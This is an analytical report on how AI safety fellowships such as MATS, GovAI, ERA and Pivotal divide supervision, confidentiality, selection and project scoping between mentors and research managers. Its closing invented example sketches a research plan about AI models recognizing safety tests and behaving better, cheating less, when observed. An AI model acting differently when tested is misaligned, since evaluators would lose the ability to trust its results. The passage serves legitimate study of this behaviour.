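A research manager who works with all of a mentor's fellows can also notice problems they share. Under Scholar Support, fellows with the same mentor might have different coaches. If three fellows with different coaches were all waiting for their mentor to approve their computing budgets, each coach would see only one slow project. A single research manager would see that the mentor was holding up all three and could suggest approving the budgets together. Confidential coaches could notice some of these shared problems if MATS assigned them by stream, but they could not raise them with the mentor.

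Fellows can also pass criticism of a mentor through a third person. Perez's fellows were invited each week to say what he could do better, but it is easier to tell someone else that meetings are too short than to tell the mentor. Anonymity gives fellows only limited protection. According to MATS, the median fellow in Winter 2024-25 shared a mentor with only two others, so a mentor who received an anonymous complaint would have had few people to suspect.

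### What can a fellow still keep private?

Rocket and colleagues wrote that, under the new model, staff would summarize problems, project directions and other trends for mentors "with scholar consent". MATS repeated the phrase when it described the winter program. In principle, then, a fellow could ask a research manager to leave something out.

Routine reporting complicates consent. If a mentor gets a page about each fellow every Monday and one page stops arriving, the mentor will wonder why. Withholding a single item is easier, but the fellow has to remember during a frank conversation that the other person is taking notes for the mentor, and say what to leave out.

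*About my Job* describes a slightly different safeguard. Holmes leaves sensitive material out of notes for mentors, so the research manager makes the first judgment about what is private. Most people would agree that a fellow's health or family troubles are private. A stalled project is harder to classify, because it is what the mentor most needs to hear about and may also be what the fellow most wants to hide. Leaving out sensitive material protects a fellow's private life fairly well but does much less for a fellow worried about looking incompetent.

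A program could inform mentors without identifying anyone by telling them, say, that a third of fellows lose a week to computing problems in the first month. Mentors would then know to ask about common problems, but they would not know which fellow needs help this week.

MATS's current job advertisement for research managers, updated on October 29, 2026, describes work with both mentors and fellows but doesn't mention consent or confidentiality. This doesn't show that MATS has dropped the consent condition, because a job advertisement wouldn't normally include a privacy rule. But the explicit promise of consent dates from 2023, when the program was about half its present size and had just begun to employ research managers.

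### Should fellows write their own updates?

A reader of MATS's account of the winter program raised a different objection to the reports. Communicating well with a mentor, sometimes called "managing up", may be one of the most important soft skills in research, and fellows get less practice at it when their research manager writes the weekly report. The reader suggested that research managers write the reports at first, then gradually shift to helping fellows write their own.

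A staff member agreed that managing up matters and said it was a main focus of MATS's training for research managers. But in the staff member's view, fellows in the ten-week main phase are already rushing to finish a project, and general skills are easier to learn elsewhere than deep research experience with a MATS mentor is to find. The staff member therefore preferred to relieve fellows of managing up at first. MATS could teach it in a workshop late in the main phase, cover it in one-to-one meetings toward the end, or leave it to the extension.

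The research manager who had written Perez's reports also replied. This manager spent a fair amount of time helping fellows prepare for meetings with their supervisors, and used to have fellows edit the reports before sending them to Perez. Editing takes less time than writing from scratch and still makes a fellow think about what the mentor needs to know. It also makes consent much more meaningful, because the fellow sees the exact words before the mentor does.

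The time argument seems fairly weak for the report itself. The pilot's four questions are short, and a fellow who has just spent half an hour answering them could probably write half a page in another 20 minutes. Over ten weeks that comes to a little more than three hours, which would be a reasonable amount of time to spend practicing something researchers do throughout their careers.

A better reason for the research manager to keep writing the update is that fellows leave things out. A fellow's own update would cover only what the fellow has noticed and is willing to admit, which the mentor could learn in their weekly meeting anyway. The mentor who valued a check on what the fellow was not saying would lose it. The fellow could write the update and the research manager could add a few lines that the fellow has seen, which would preserve most of the practice and some of the second opinion.

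### The Community Manager

MATS kept the idea of a helper separate from evaluation. In both 2023 cohorts, that helper was the Community Manager, who handled conflicts and emotional problems and could refer fellows to a doctor or therapist. Rocket and colleagues considered it essential to be able to separate this work from evaluation, so that fellows would ask for help when they needed it. After the winter program, MATS stated this a little more loosely, recommending separation "when appropriate". Some exceptions are easy to justify, such as when a fellow is in danger or is harming someone else.

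Most fellows used the Community Manager's service very little. In the summer, about 15% of them accounted for most of the meetings, while around half met the Community Manager only once. In the winter, 67% went just once. The median fellow in each cohort gained no productive hours from the service, but a few gained a great deal. One told MATS that the Community Manager had noticed they were overworked and told them to take a break. Several who had hardly used the service were glad to know it was there. Scholar Support had roughly the same pattern of use, though less extreme. The pattern seems right for this service, because fellows wouldn't want a compulsory weekly meeting about conflicts they don't have.

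The role still exists, according to MATS's *Community Manager (Berkeley)* and MATS's *Community Manager (London)*.

In principle, a fellow can take the project to the research manager and private troubles to the Community Manager. But many problems involve both. A fellow who sleeps badly works slowly, and then worries about it. Fellows also tend to confide in whoever they see most. In the winter survey, one fellow praised their research manager for emotional support, particularly of another fellow in the stream who was struggling, and a second respondent credited theirs with preventing worse burnout. Neither seems to have minded that the research manager also reported to the mentor. A fellow who does mind needs to know how the two roles differ before confiding in either person, because a confidence is hard to take back.

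### Do research managers influence selection?

Research managers have had some influence over how many fellows a mentor gets. For Winter 2024-25, 87 prospective mentors applied to MATS. They wanted 223 fellows in total, and MATS had room for about 80. Twelve outside advisors rated the applicants. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and took some of those between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. It then used the advisors' ratings and recommendations to decide how many fellows each mentor should have. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from research managers and fellows.

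Research managers also rate mentors, so a mentor who cancels meetings or ignores messages might get fewer fellows next time, and a fellow's complaint can have an effect without anyone confronting the mentor. It is sensible to use what research managers know, since an outside advisor can judge a research agenda but has rarely watched the mentor supervise anyone. But a research manager needs a mentor's trust to be of any help, and some mentors may be less open about their shortcomings with someone who will later rate them.

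MATS planned to use almost the same process for Summer 2025. In September 2026, it advertised for someone to run mentor selection, a job that involved gathering evaluations from a selection committee and advisors, then proposing how to allocate fellows. The advertisement's short job description does not mention research managers, though they may still contribute.

Research managers' part in judging fellows is less clear. According to MATS's May 2026 job advertisement, *Extension Program Manager*, program managers coordinate the reviewers who select fellows for the extension and any further extensions, while research managers "own the individual fellow relationship". MATS appears to be trying to have different people support fellows and select them. The advertisement doesn't mention research managers having a vote, but reviewers could still ask for their opinions.

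Information about fellows also moves upward within MATS. *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months* lists, among the uses of the job, letting MATS track patterns in participants and their engagement. Senior research managers tell a director every week which fellows and projects are at risk. Without these reports, MATS would be slow to help fellows who are struggling. But the 2023 promise of consent concerned summaries for mentors, and a fellow who agreed to those has not clearly agreed to let the staff who run the extension discuss their difficulties. The risk to the fellow may be small, especially if reviewers never see the weekly reports. It would be smaller still if MATS published who receives which information.

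At GovAI, research managers openly take part in selection. According to GovAI's advertisement for its London post, they grade applications, interview candidates and recommend whom to admit, as well as meeting fellows every week. Those admission decisions are made before the fellowship starts, so a fellow's bad week can't affect them. At MATS, fellows probably worry most about the extension decision, which comes after the research manager has heard about most of their bad weeks.

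## How do other fellowships divide supervision?

Before a fellowship starts, GovAI's research managers choose fellows, ask colleagues for project ideas, recruit supervisors and pair them with incoming fellows. The research manager a fellow meets every week may therefore have already graded their application, interviewed them and picked their supervisor. Other programs use the same job title for quite different work, and a few don't use it.

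### One mentor and one manager

GovAI runs two three-month fellowships a year in each of its offices. The London cohorts have 40 to 50 fellows, with 10 to 15 per research manager. The Washington cohorts are about half that size, with around ten fellows per manager. The supervisor comments on the work, while the manager looks after goals and deadlines and helps the fellow look for a next job. For many fellows this help matters as much as the project, since the program attracts lawyers, engineers and government officials who are changing careers.

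Fifteen fellows is a lot, since Holmes spent about 90 minutes a week on each fellow at MATS, which would come to 22.5 hours a week for 15. GovAI's managers also run seminars and host guest speakers. The schedule probably makes this workload more manageable, because the fellowships run from January to April and from June to August, leaving several months of the year for selecting fellows and recruiting supervisors.

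For a research manager post starting in May 2026, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), in Massachusetts, set aside 70% of the manager's time for research management and 30% for running the program, or about 28 and 12 hours of a 40-hour week. The 12 hours go to reading groups, workshops, a speaker series and a weekly brief on developments in the field. The 28 hours include interviewing applicants, meeting fellows one-to-one and giving fairly technical help. Managers coach fellows through debugging, preparing the literature, analyzing data and designing experiments. They also talk to mentors to clarify the research objectives.

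The number of fellows a manager can support in 28 hours depends on how much of this help they need. At Holmes's 90 minutes each, the manager could support 18, but only seven if each fellow's data and code took four hours a week. CBAI planned to double its cohort and quadruple its staff in 2026, which suggests it wanted more staff time for each fellow, although it was also expanding from one summer cohort to three cohorts a year.

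Pivotal used to give its managers much of the matching work that GovAI's managers still do. For the winter 2025 fellowship, it hired managers to review research proposals, refine the projects and pair fellows with mentors. By that summer, applicants instead applied to one or more named mentors, who already had research directions in which a fellow could contribute. Pivotal called this a mentor-first approach and expected it to give projects a clear scope from the start. Applicants could still ask Pivotal to find them a mentor, but it advised those who did to apply to ERA as well.

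Pivotal kept its research managers after the change. Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026) promise each fellow weekly support from a manager in addition to the weekly mentor meeting, in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*. The manager still helps with scoping, obstacles and career plans, so a mentor's research direction is evidently not yet a finished plan.

Pivotal is also very probably the employer for the part-time London post with 8 to 14 fellows per manager, though the listing, *Research Manager, AI Governance*, doesn't name one. It had the same deadline, April 26, 2026, as *Biosecurity Research Manager*, a similarly worded listing on the same job board for a London manager with 8 to 12 fellows. Six days before that deadline, Häberli and colleagues announced that Pivotal was looking for research managers in AI safety and biodefense. Pivotal also offers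 the research extensions that the AI governance listing mentions. GovAI is in London too, but it is a less likely match because its posts are full-time and its fellowships are about AI policy.

The match is imperfect. Two such managers could cover nearly all of Pivotal's cohort of about 25, although Pivotal also takes technical fellows. The figures may include people on extensions. Both listings carry AI-generated summaries, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

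In smaller programs, a research manager may run much of the fellowship. Principles of Intelligence wants its manager in Cape Town to help about 24 fellows get past obstacles, uphold research standards, and keep the program running smoothly from the opening retreat to the final symposium. At the Institute for Law & AI, one person does still more, finding outside mentors, matching each fellow with a mentor and a project, holding regular one-to-one check-ins and team meetings, and planning support for fellows after they leave.

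### ERA's managers start before the fellowship

ERA admits fellows first and finds them mentors afterward. Tilman Räuker and Gideon Futerman described how this worked in 2023, when ERA was the Existential Risk Alliance and its fellows studied other threats to humanity's survival as well as AI. (Räuker later worked at Pivotal, which may be one reason its early design was so similar.)

Fellows arrived with their own proposals but no mentor to judge them, so the research manager did. Before the program started, the manager helped each fellow refine the proposal and work through its theory of change, and looked for a suitable mentor, who could then adjust the scope further. Clarifying the theory of change took one to three hours of meetings per fellow, plus one or two hours of reading. A manager with 15 fellows would spend 30 to 75 hours on this before the first day, not counting the search for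 mentors.

ERA gave managers six questions for scoping a project: who it needs, what result would count as a success, when it is due, where help could come from, why it is worth doing, and how it will be done.

A manager can ask all of these questions without being an expert in the subject, which was useful because ERA's managers often weren't. The answers were most useful when a project changed direction. Suppose a fellow plans to use companies' records to estimate how much computing power they use to train AI, and then learns that the records are secret. If the fellow has written down that the purpose was to help regulators notice very large training runs, the fellow and the manager can look for another sign of such runs, perhaps electricity use. Without that statement, they would have to start over.

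During the fellowship, the manager and the mentor divided the work much as they do at MATS. ERA also expected managers to help fellows get better at particular skills, and its guidance on coaching, which draws on the management book *Managing to Change the World*, has four steps:

1. The manager and the researcher set a goal together, describing the behavior or result they want and the date by which they want it.
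2. They think of resources that could help.
3. They make a plan.
4. The researcher carries out the plan and reports on it in the weekly meetings.

A fellow whose drafts bury their conclusions might set a goal of writing, by Friday, a two-page summary that someone working on a different project can follow. "Write more clearly" would be a poor goal because it has no date and nobody could tell whether the fellow had met it. The resources might be a good summary by a former fellow and a colleague willing to read the new one. The fellow might plan to outline the summary on Wednesday and write it on Thursday. At the next weekly meeting, the fellow would tell the manager which parts the colleague misunderstood, and they could set another goal.

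ERA recommended short tasks with short deadlines, which suit a program that lasts two or three months. It also recognized that a fellowship differs from an ordinary job. Managers in a research organization have to keep staff satisfied for years and fit their work into a shared agenda, but ERA's managers had less reason to do either.

ERA's guidance says that weekly meetings should take place at a fixed time, begin on a light note and follow an agenda that the manager has prepared. The manager should lead and take notes, then ask whether the fellow wants to add anything. The meeting should cover current obstacles, progress on last week's task and goals for the next week. ERA advised managers not to add topics on the spot, so that fellows could come prepared. Some fellows wanted more unstructured time, even though ERA's sample agenda for the second week included an "open space" for whatever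 they found useful. Others wanted more meetings with the manager and the mentor together, which would have saved the manager from relaying messages between fellow and mentor.

ERA also published how long this took. Each fellow's weekly meeting lasted an hour and needed half an hour of preparation. The manager might also spend up to half an hour commenting on work, an hour discussing ideas and careers, an hour chatting around the office and half an hour on Slack. Each fellow therefore took between 1.5 and 4.5 hours of a manager's week. Holmes's average at MATS was 1.5 hours, the bottom of that range.

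These hours are hard to reconcile with some of ERA's later staffing. In its 2025 advertisement, ERA gave each manager up to 15 projects or fellows. Fifteen would take 22.5 hours a week at 1.5 hours each, or 67.5 at 4.5 hours each. A manager with a full load would have to cut back on the informal conversations, which some 2023 fellows found the most valuable part of having a manager.

A listing from April 2026, *AI Research Managers, Technical, Governance, or Technical AI Governance*, has a lighter load of 5 to 8 projects for about 5 to 20 hours a week. It is probably ERA's too, since the post is remote or in Cambridge and the title names ERA's three research streams. Even so, eight projects at 1.5 hours each take 12 hours a week, so someone working five hours could manage only three. In its guidance, ERA warns new managers against squeezing management in between other commitments, which part-time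 managers may find hard to avoid.

ERA still admits fellows before matching them with mentors. It scheduled its last interviews for the Winter 2027 program for early October, and the program starts on January 18. In the roughly three months between, staff develop project ideas with the admitted fellows and match them with mentors, according to ERA's *About the Fellowship*. Fellows can suggest a mentor, but the research manager makes the final match, and ERA avoids promising any particular mentor in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. During the program, the mentor gives feedback in a weekly one-hour call.

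The managers have changed more. In 2023, some fellows found them too junior. ERA now describes its managers as active researchers, many past or prospective ERA mentors, who comment on the research when they know the subject. The 2025 advertisement also allowed for managers to mentor fellows directly. The program has narrowed to AI, with 30 to 35 fellows in streams of about 8 to 12, so a manager can specialize. Fellows may now get a second expert opinion from their research manager, which depended much more on luck in 2023.

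### Supervision without a research manager

London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs uses teams instead of individual projects. In its 13-week program starting January 11, 2027, teams of three or four will each write an academic paper under one experienced supervisor. In the first week, staff will help participants evaluate a handful of projects, then form teams based on participants' preferences. Over the remaining 12 weeks, staff will offer career coaching and help with accountability and productivity. LASR also expects team members to hold each other accountable. Its announcement doesn't use the title "research manager" for any of these staff, but they do much of the same work.

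SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, leaves far more to the mentor. It is remote and part-time, and its mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months. According to SPAR's *Apps now open for Spring 2026*, mentors propose a project, decide what to ask applicants and choose as many mentees as they want, or none. They then spend 2 to 10 hours a week supervising the work. SPAR's staff publicize the project, handle administration and can pay for computing.

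The mentor therefore does both the planning and the checking in. On an older version of its website, SPAR expected mentors to meet the whole team every week and each mentee individually every week or two. SPAR itself checks progress by requiring regular written reports from mentees. Its July 2025 listing, *Mentor*, specified one at the midpoint and one at the end. A midpoint report would reach SPAR about six weeks into a three-month project, while weekly meetings could reveal well before then that the project was stuck. More frequent reports would help if someone read them and acted on them.

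Providing much more supervision would be expensive at SPAR's size. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Even with only one mentee per project and 15 mentees per research manager, it would need nine managers. SPAR's mentors are also often less senior than those elsewhere, since it looks for research experience comparable to that of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow. Planning other people's work is part of the attraction for them, and SPAR advertises research management experience as a benefit to mentors.

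In the Anthropic Fellows Program, a single company funds the fellows, mentors them and has them work on some of its own highest-priority safety questions. It also hired over 40% of the first cohort full-time. Fellows there may therefore feel especially strong pressure to hide problems from their mentors.

The table gives the main features of each program. Pivotal's number of fellows per manager comes from the April 2026 listing, and ERA's from its 2025 advertisement.

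| Program | Length | Mentor contact | Research manager or substitute | Fellows per manager | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, London | 12 weeks | Supervisor gives feedback, frequency not stated | Research manager, weekly | 10 to 15 | Not stated |
| GovAI, Washington | 12 weeks | Supervisor gives feedback, frequency not stated | Research manager, weekly | About 10 | Not stated |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | Weekly one-to-one meeting | Research manager, weekly | Probably 8 to 14 | Up to 6 months |
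| ERA | 10 weeks | Weekly call of an hour | Research manager, regularly | Up to 15 | 6 months or more for top fellows |
| CBAI | Not stated | Mentor, frequency not stated | Research manager, frequent one-to-one meetings | Not stated | Not stated |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | One supervisor per team of 3 or 4 | Program staff and teammates | Not stated | Not stated |
| SPAR | 3 months, part-time | Mentor supervises for 2 to 10 hours a week | Mentor, plus written reports | None | Possible |

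### Why the designs differ

How a program divides supervision depends largely on whether it finds the mentor or the fellow first. A mentor who chooses a fellow for a project has already roughly settled the topic, so a research manager can start on goals and deadlines on the first day. At ERA, the manager may have to assess a proposal for weeks before a mentor sees it. That takes knowledge of the field, which may be why ERA asks for a deep understanding of AI safety while GovAI's London office treats research experience as optional. GovAI's managers also arrange supervisors, but its fellows settle on a project after they arrive, when they already have a supervisor to consult.

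Pivotal's applicants complete a separate section for each mentor they apply to, and shortlisted applicants do a work task specific to that mentor. Someone with the mentor's expertise has to judge the results, probably often the mentor. ERA's staff select the fellows, which takes staff time but spares mentors the screening that takes up so much of their time at MATS. But an ERA mentor may end up with a fellow and a project they wouldn't have picked, and may care less about them.

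Admitting fellows first suits people whose ideas don't fit an existing mentor's agenda, and people from other fields who don't yet know which agenda they would fit. Putting mentors first seems better for people who want to join an established line of research. Pivotal's reasons for switching were reasonable, but they were predictions about how projects would turn out, since it announced them before running a cohort the new way.

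The type of research affects what managers do for fellows. CBAI's fellows work on policy and on technical subjects such as interpretability and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as intended), so its managers need to help with experiments and data, for example by reading code that gives strange results. GovAI's managers in Washington give strategic advice on projects meant for American policymakers and introduce fellows to people who work on the same issues. An introduction may be all a policy fellow needs if they can't find an official willing to talk.

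GovAI's London office also runs an Applied Track for work other than traditional research. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, the projects come from GovAI or from partner organizations, which in summer 2026 included the UK's AI Security Institute. Because an organization already wants the result, the project's purpose should be easier to settle, but the manager may have another set of expectations to track.

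The subject seems to have less effect on how many fellows a manager takes. The two London listings that are probably Pivotal's give almost the same range for governance and biosecurity, and ERA set a limit of 15 for managers of both technical and governance fellows. Working hours probably matter more, and the biosecurity post allows anywhere from 20 to 40 a week. A manager working 20 hours with 12 fellows would have 100 minutes a week for each if they spent no time running events. Working 40 hours would double that.

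Supervising teams takes less of a mentor's time than supervising individuals. If each of Pivotal's 25 or so fellows meets a mentor weekly, that makes about 25 meetings a week. LASR would put the same number of people into seven or eight teams, and each team could meet its supervisor together to discuss its one project. Staff would also have seven or eight projects to follow instead of 25. But participants in teams have less say over what they work on, and a bad choice of project wastes 13 weeks for three or four people instead of one. ERA admits everyone individually, but it lets fellows work in teams if they want to and tries to match those teams with mentors.

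Part-time work also reduces the need for a research manager. A SPAR mentee might work ten hours between weekly mentor meetings, while a full-time fellow works about 40 and can go much further in the wrong direction before the mentor finds out.

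## How do fellows settle on a project, and who checks the plan?

In a ten-week program, a fellow who gives up on a project after three weeks has used 30% of the main phase. The fellow has probably learned something, but has seven weeks left to find another question, get results and present them. A poor project that nobody stops is worse, because it takes up all ten weeks and the mentor's hours as well.

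Mentors are usually the best people to prevent this. Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI models work internally, and has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, he describes a supervisor's main contribution as "research taste", which includes choosing a good problem and knowing when to leave a dead end. Researchers acquire taste slowly because they get poor feedback on their choices, but a mentor who has it may see in minutes that a question is too big for ten weeks.

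Choosing a project still takes mentor time, because judging an idea once is rarely enough. The fellow reads more and comes back with a different version. If the fellow and mentor meet for an hour a week, three rounds take three weeks, and a mentor with four fellows would spend 12 hours on this before most of the research had begun.

Some indirect evidence suggests that settling on one project helps. In Summer 2023, the number of MATS fellows who named their publication record as a career obstacle rose between the start and end of the main phase. The following winter, it fell. MATS suggested that the winter fellows had aimed more deliberately at a publishable project, instead of changing projects repeatedly or doing work they couldn't publish. But the winter main phase was also two weeks longer and had mostly new mentors, and either difference could explain the result.

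### How far do mentors choose the project?

Rocket and colleagues found in a survey that about a quarter of fellows in Summer 2023 had complete control over their research direction. Another quarter took an assigned project or picked one from a list, and the rest were somewhere in between. The next winter, mentors most often "shaped" the project without assigning it.

Mentors' practices still vary as much. Most of the examples below come from MATS's *Autumn 2026*, and the last from MATS's *Lee Sharkey*.

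| Stream | Who suggests projects | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity benchmarks | Mentors | Mentors assign the direction, and the fellow chooses how to pursue it |
| Physical defenses against engineered pathogens | Mentors, in a short list | Mentors and fellow discuss which project suits the fellow |
| Alignment Research Center | Mentor | Mentor and fellow, within the center's research goals |
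| AI for biosecurity | Mainly the fellow, within broad themes | The fellow, if the mentor agrees |
| Lee Sharkey's interpretability stream | Mentor and fellow | Mentor and fellow, by consensus |

Sharkey, who works at the company Goodfire, won't tell fellows to pursue a particular direction, because in Sharkey's experience good research depends on wanting to do it. Assigning a project can weaken that motivation, and it also gives the fellow less practice at choosing. But beginners can be very motivated to work on bad questions. One fellow in Winter 2023-24 thought their research would have been far less valuable without their mentor's advice on directions. Another, whose mentor left the direction open, felt mostly on their own.

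A mentor who assigns a project, or offers a list to choose from, does much of the thinking before the fellow arrives. The mentor can do this once for several fellows and outside the weekly meetings, though it doesn't necessarily take less time.

In the stream led by Anthropic researchers, project selection starts with a pitch session. In Summer 2026, according to MATS, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations presented projects there. Fellows can also pitch their own ideas. They then have about a week to try out projects and look for reasons the projects might fail before submitting their preferences. Fellows receive their assignments in the second week, and whoever pitched a project normally becomes its primary mentor.

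Each mentor explains a project once to a group of fellows, who do the initial testing. In a week, they can discover that a dataset doesn't exist or that a model is too expensive to run, but they probably can't tell whether the results will be interesting.

Other mentors also allow time to try out projects. The AI for biosecurity mentor lets a fellow explore several in the first week, and a London mentor who wants fellows strong in mathematics gives them time to work on each of a few problems before choosing one, according to MATS.

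### GovAI's two weeks of exploration

GovAI's London fellows spend two weeks scoping a project and then ten weeks carrying it out. In the scoping phase, each fellow works out which project would be most valuable, with advice from their supervisor, their research manager and the wider GovAI community. The research manager then comments on the plan.

The supervisor no longer has to come up with ideas or be the only person to react to them. GovAI's staff and contacts do much of that work, and the research manager keeps the fellow progressing toward a decision. This suits policy research because a project's value depends heavily on whether anyone needs the answer, and several people in government or at a think tank can judge that better than one supervisor.

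Fellows are less likely to find out through conversation whether a method will work. For example, a fellow who wants to compare how five countries inspect AI companies may learn within two weeks that regulators would read the comparison, but not find out until week six that two of the countries won't answer questions. The fellow may also choose a subject that the supervisor, whom GovAI assigned beforehand, doesn't know well.

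Two weeks of exploration take up a sixth of the fellowship, which seems reasonable if they prevent even a few bad choices. It is hard to tell whether one week would do as well. GovAI reports that around 90% of fellows are very likely to recommend the fellowship, but that figure covers the whole program.

### The MATS research plan

MATS has long relied on written research plans. In both 2023 cohorts, every fellow had to submit one halfway through the main phase (about five weeks into the ten-week winter program). The plan had three parts: the threat or risk factor behind the research, a theory of change, and a project plan that followed the SMART principles (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound). MATS's research managers held a workshop and office hours to help fellows write it.

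In Winter 2023-24, ten MATS alumni graded the plans and gave fellows feedback. The median scores were 15 out of 20 for the threat, 32 out of 40 for the theory of change, and 32 out of 40 for the planned activities and outputs. The median total was 76 out of 100 (medians of parts needn't add up to the median of the whole). MATS concluded that most fellows could formulate and present a research plan effectively. That may be true, but the scores are hard to interpret without knowing how generous the graders were or how an experienced researcher's plan would have scored.

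Alumni graders check whether the project has a purpose and a realistic schedule, so the mentor doesn't have to. They have been through the program, their time presumably costs less than a mentor's, and they have no stake in the project. A mentor who has believed in a research agenda for years may no longer ask how it reduces risk. The summer before, when seven alumni and one staff member did the grading, fellows tended to lose the most points on the threat and the theory of change, which suggests that plans did need checking on this point.

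The plan also served as a draft grant application. For the winter cohort, MATS redesigned it around the application form of the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives grants for AI safety research, and one of the fund's grantmakers ran a workshop. At the start of the program, 69% of fellows were unconfident about submitting a grant proposal. By the end, 82% were confident, and the fund supported 30 of the 42 fellows who applied. MATS partly credited the new design for fellows' progress, but confidence rose almost as much under the earlier version, from 70% unconfident to 80% confident. Writing a plan in any format, or spending a few months among researchers who apply for grants, may matter more than the design.

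Rocket and colleagues reported that some fellows in Summer 2023 neglected the plan because they didn't intend to apply for the extension, or because they already had funding and didn't expect the grade to matter much. Some mentors told fellows to put their research first, which may have been the right advice for a fellow with a good project and four weeks left. But the fellows who neglected the plan for these reasons weren't necessarily those who needed it least.

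The bigger problem is that a plan due in week five of a ten-week program comes too late to help a fellow much in choosing a project. If a grader points out in week six that the theory of change is unsound, the fellow can rewrite the introduction or start again with four weeks left, and most will rewrite the introduction. A plan written halfway through is more useful for deciding what to do with the remaining weeks and the months after the program.

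MATS now describes an earlier start. In its account of the 2026 program, fellows typically scope a project with their mentor in the early weeks, then revise a research plan while checking in with mentors and research managers. They still submit a formal project proposal or research plan, traditionally due midway through the program. Reviewers assess it without knowing who wrote it, as part of the extension decision. A fellow may therefore get informal criticism in the second week and a formal review in the fifth or sixth.

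### Do the grades predict anything?

*Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares the grades with what happened to the fellows. (SRP and FRP are MATS's abbreviations for two versions of the plan.) It is part of *MATS fellow selection* (2026), the unsigned analysis that is also the source of the Summer 2026 applicant numbers. The comparison covers three cohorts, from Winter 2024-25 to the winter program of early 2026, and uses rank correlations, where 1 means that graders and mentors ranked the fellows in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

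| Cohort | Fellows compared with mentor ratings | Correlation with mentor ratings | Correlation with number of publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024-25 | 72 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 0.11 | -0.04 |
| Winter 2026 | 86 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

These relationships are weak. With 72 fellows, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.23 about one time in 20, and the apparent decline over the three cohorts could also be chance. The publication figure for the last cohort is not very informative, because the analysis dates from May 10, 2026, about six weeks after that cohort's main phase ended.

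The grades could still be right despite the low correlations. Graders look for a convincing link between the project and a risk, while mentors mostly see how well someone does research. Mentors' ratings are also fairly crude, since the same analysis found that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of their variation. But a program shouldn't use the grade as a substitute for the mentor's opinion or expect it to identify who will publish.

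The analysis recommends keeping the plan as a "forcing function", a requirement that makes fellows do thinking they would otherwise put off. That seems right, but the correlations can't confirm it, because every fellow had to write a plan and there is nobody to compare them with. The grades would predict nothing even if writing the plan improved all the projects equally.

### Nanda's training phase and sprint

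Nanda has fellows test projects before the main phase begins. In Winter 2023-24, Nanda accepted 30 people into a remote training phase of about five weeks. For the first three weeks, they watched Nanda do research live, attended lectures, read papers in groups, brainstormed open problems and programmed in pairs. They spent the last two weeks on a research sprint, also in pairs. Nanda then chose ten people for the main phase, mainly based on their sprints, and the accepted pairs continued their sprint projects in Berkeley.

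The process has become longer and more selective. For the program that began in January 2026, applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem of their choice and sent Nanda a write-up. About 32 entered what Nanda now calls the exploration phase, which had three weeks of part-time preparation that could include projects lasting several days, followed by a two-week full-time sprint. About eight advanced to 12 weeks in Berkeley, where Nanda met each pair for an hour and a half a week. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced the same numbers for the following round, with exploration from February 2 to March 6 and the main phase from June 1 to August 21.

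By the start of the main phase, a fellow has chosen at least two problems and seen how each turned out. Nanda supplies a long list of suggestions and judges the results, but the participants do nearly all of the exploring. They also learn from each other, because Nanda is one person and there are more than 30 of them. The main phase has about four pairs, and meeting with them takes Nanda roughly six hours a week.

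Nanda says all recent fellows in the stream have published a paper at a leading machine learning conference as joint first authors. The sprint probably helped. But Nanda picks about eight fellows from 32 people who had already beaten many other applicants, and people selected this way might publish after almost any kind of scoping.

The burden falls mainly on those who don't advance. If 24 people leave after the sprint, they have put in 48 weeks of full-time work between them. MATS now pays a stipend for the exploration phase, but in Winter 2023-24 it had money for only 24 trainees, and 15 others took part unpaid. (The total exceeds 30 because MATS also admitted auditors, who knew they couldn't advance.) Nanda warns applicants that some people find the competition very stressful, that the phase has little structure, and that it is hard to combine with a full-time job.

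Many of them still benefit from their work. In Summer 2025, five found other MATS mentors through the exploration phase, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. Arthur Conmy, another MATS mentor, planned to interview people from the sprint whom Nanda couldn't take in Summer 2026.

A sprint may also reveal ability that an application misses. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, from the same unsigned analysis, followed 23 of Nanda's trainees who were also in MATS's general selection process for Summer 2026. Fourteen scored too low to advance normally, but at least one stream ranked eight of them. Nanda's own stream may have done the ranking, so this isn't good evidence that other mentors saw the same promise.

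Few mentors could copy the whole arrangement, because it needs a large pool of applicants and problems that a pair can make progress on in two weeks. Asking applicants for a proposal is a simpler way to move scoping into admissions. MATS says some streams may ask Winter 2027 applicants for a longer research proposal. ERA does some of the scoping between admission and the first day, when its research managers help fellows refine their proposals.

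### An invented example: from a vague idea to a plan

Oskar, a fictional fellow, begins a ten-week main phase wanting to "look into whether AI models behave differently when they're being tested". Nobody could tell when such a project was finished, or when it had failed. On Tuesday his research manager asks who would use the answer and what result would make him give up. He can't answer either question, so he spends a day writing one page:

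- Threat: Companies decide whether to release a model partly on the basis of safety tests. A model that recognizes the tests and behaves better in them could pass and then cause harm.
- How the project would reduce it: If removing certain clues from a test brings out the bad behavior, people who write tests can remove those clues.
- First experiment, by Friday of week 1: Take 30 office tasks on which a model could cheat. Rewrite each one without the signs of a test, such as an obviously made-up company. Run both versions 40 times and count how often the model cheats.
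- Stopping rule, on Wednesday of week 2: If removing the signs raises the rate of cheating by less than five percentage points, drop the question and take one from the mentor's list.
- Later steps: In weeks 3 to 6, remove the signs one at a time and try three more models. In weeks 7 to 9, write the paper. In week 10, present it.

Oskar's mentor reads the page in ten minutes and finds a flaw. Rewriting a task to remove the signs of a test may also make the task easier or harder, and that might explain any difference in cheating. The mentor tells him to add a third version, reworded but with the signs left in, and compare the version without signs against it. This brings the experiment to 3,600 runs. The research manager had asked about the purpose and the dates but hadn't noticed the problem.

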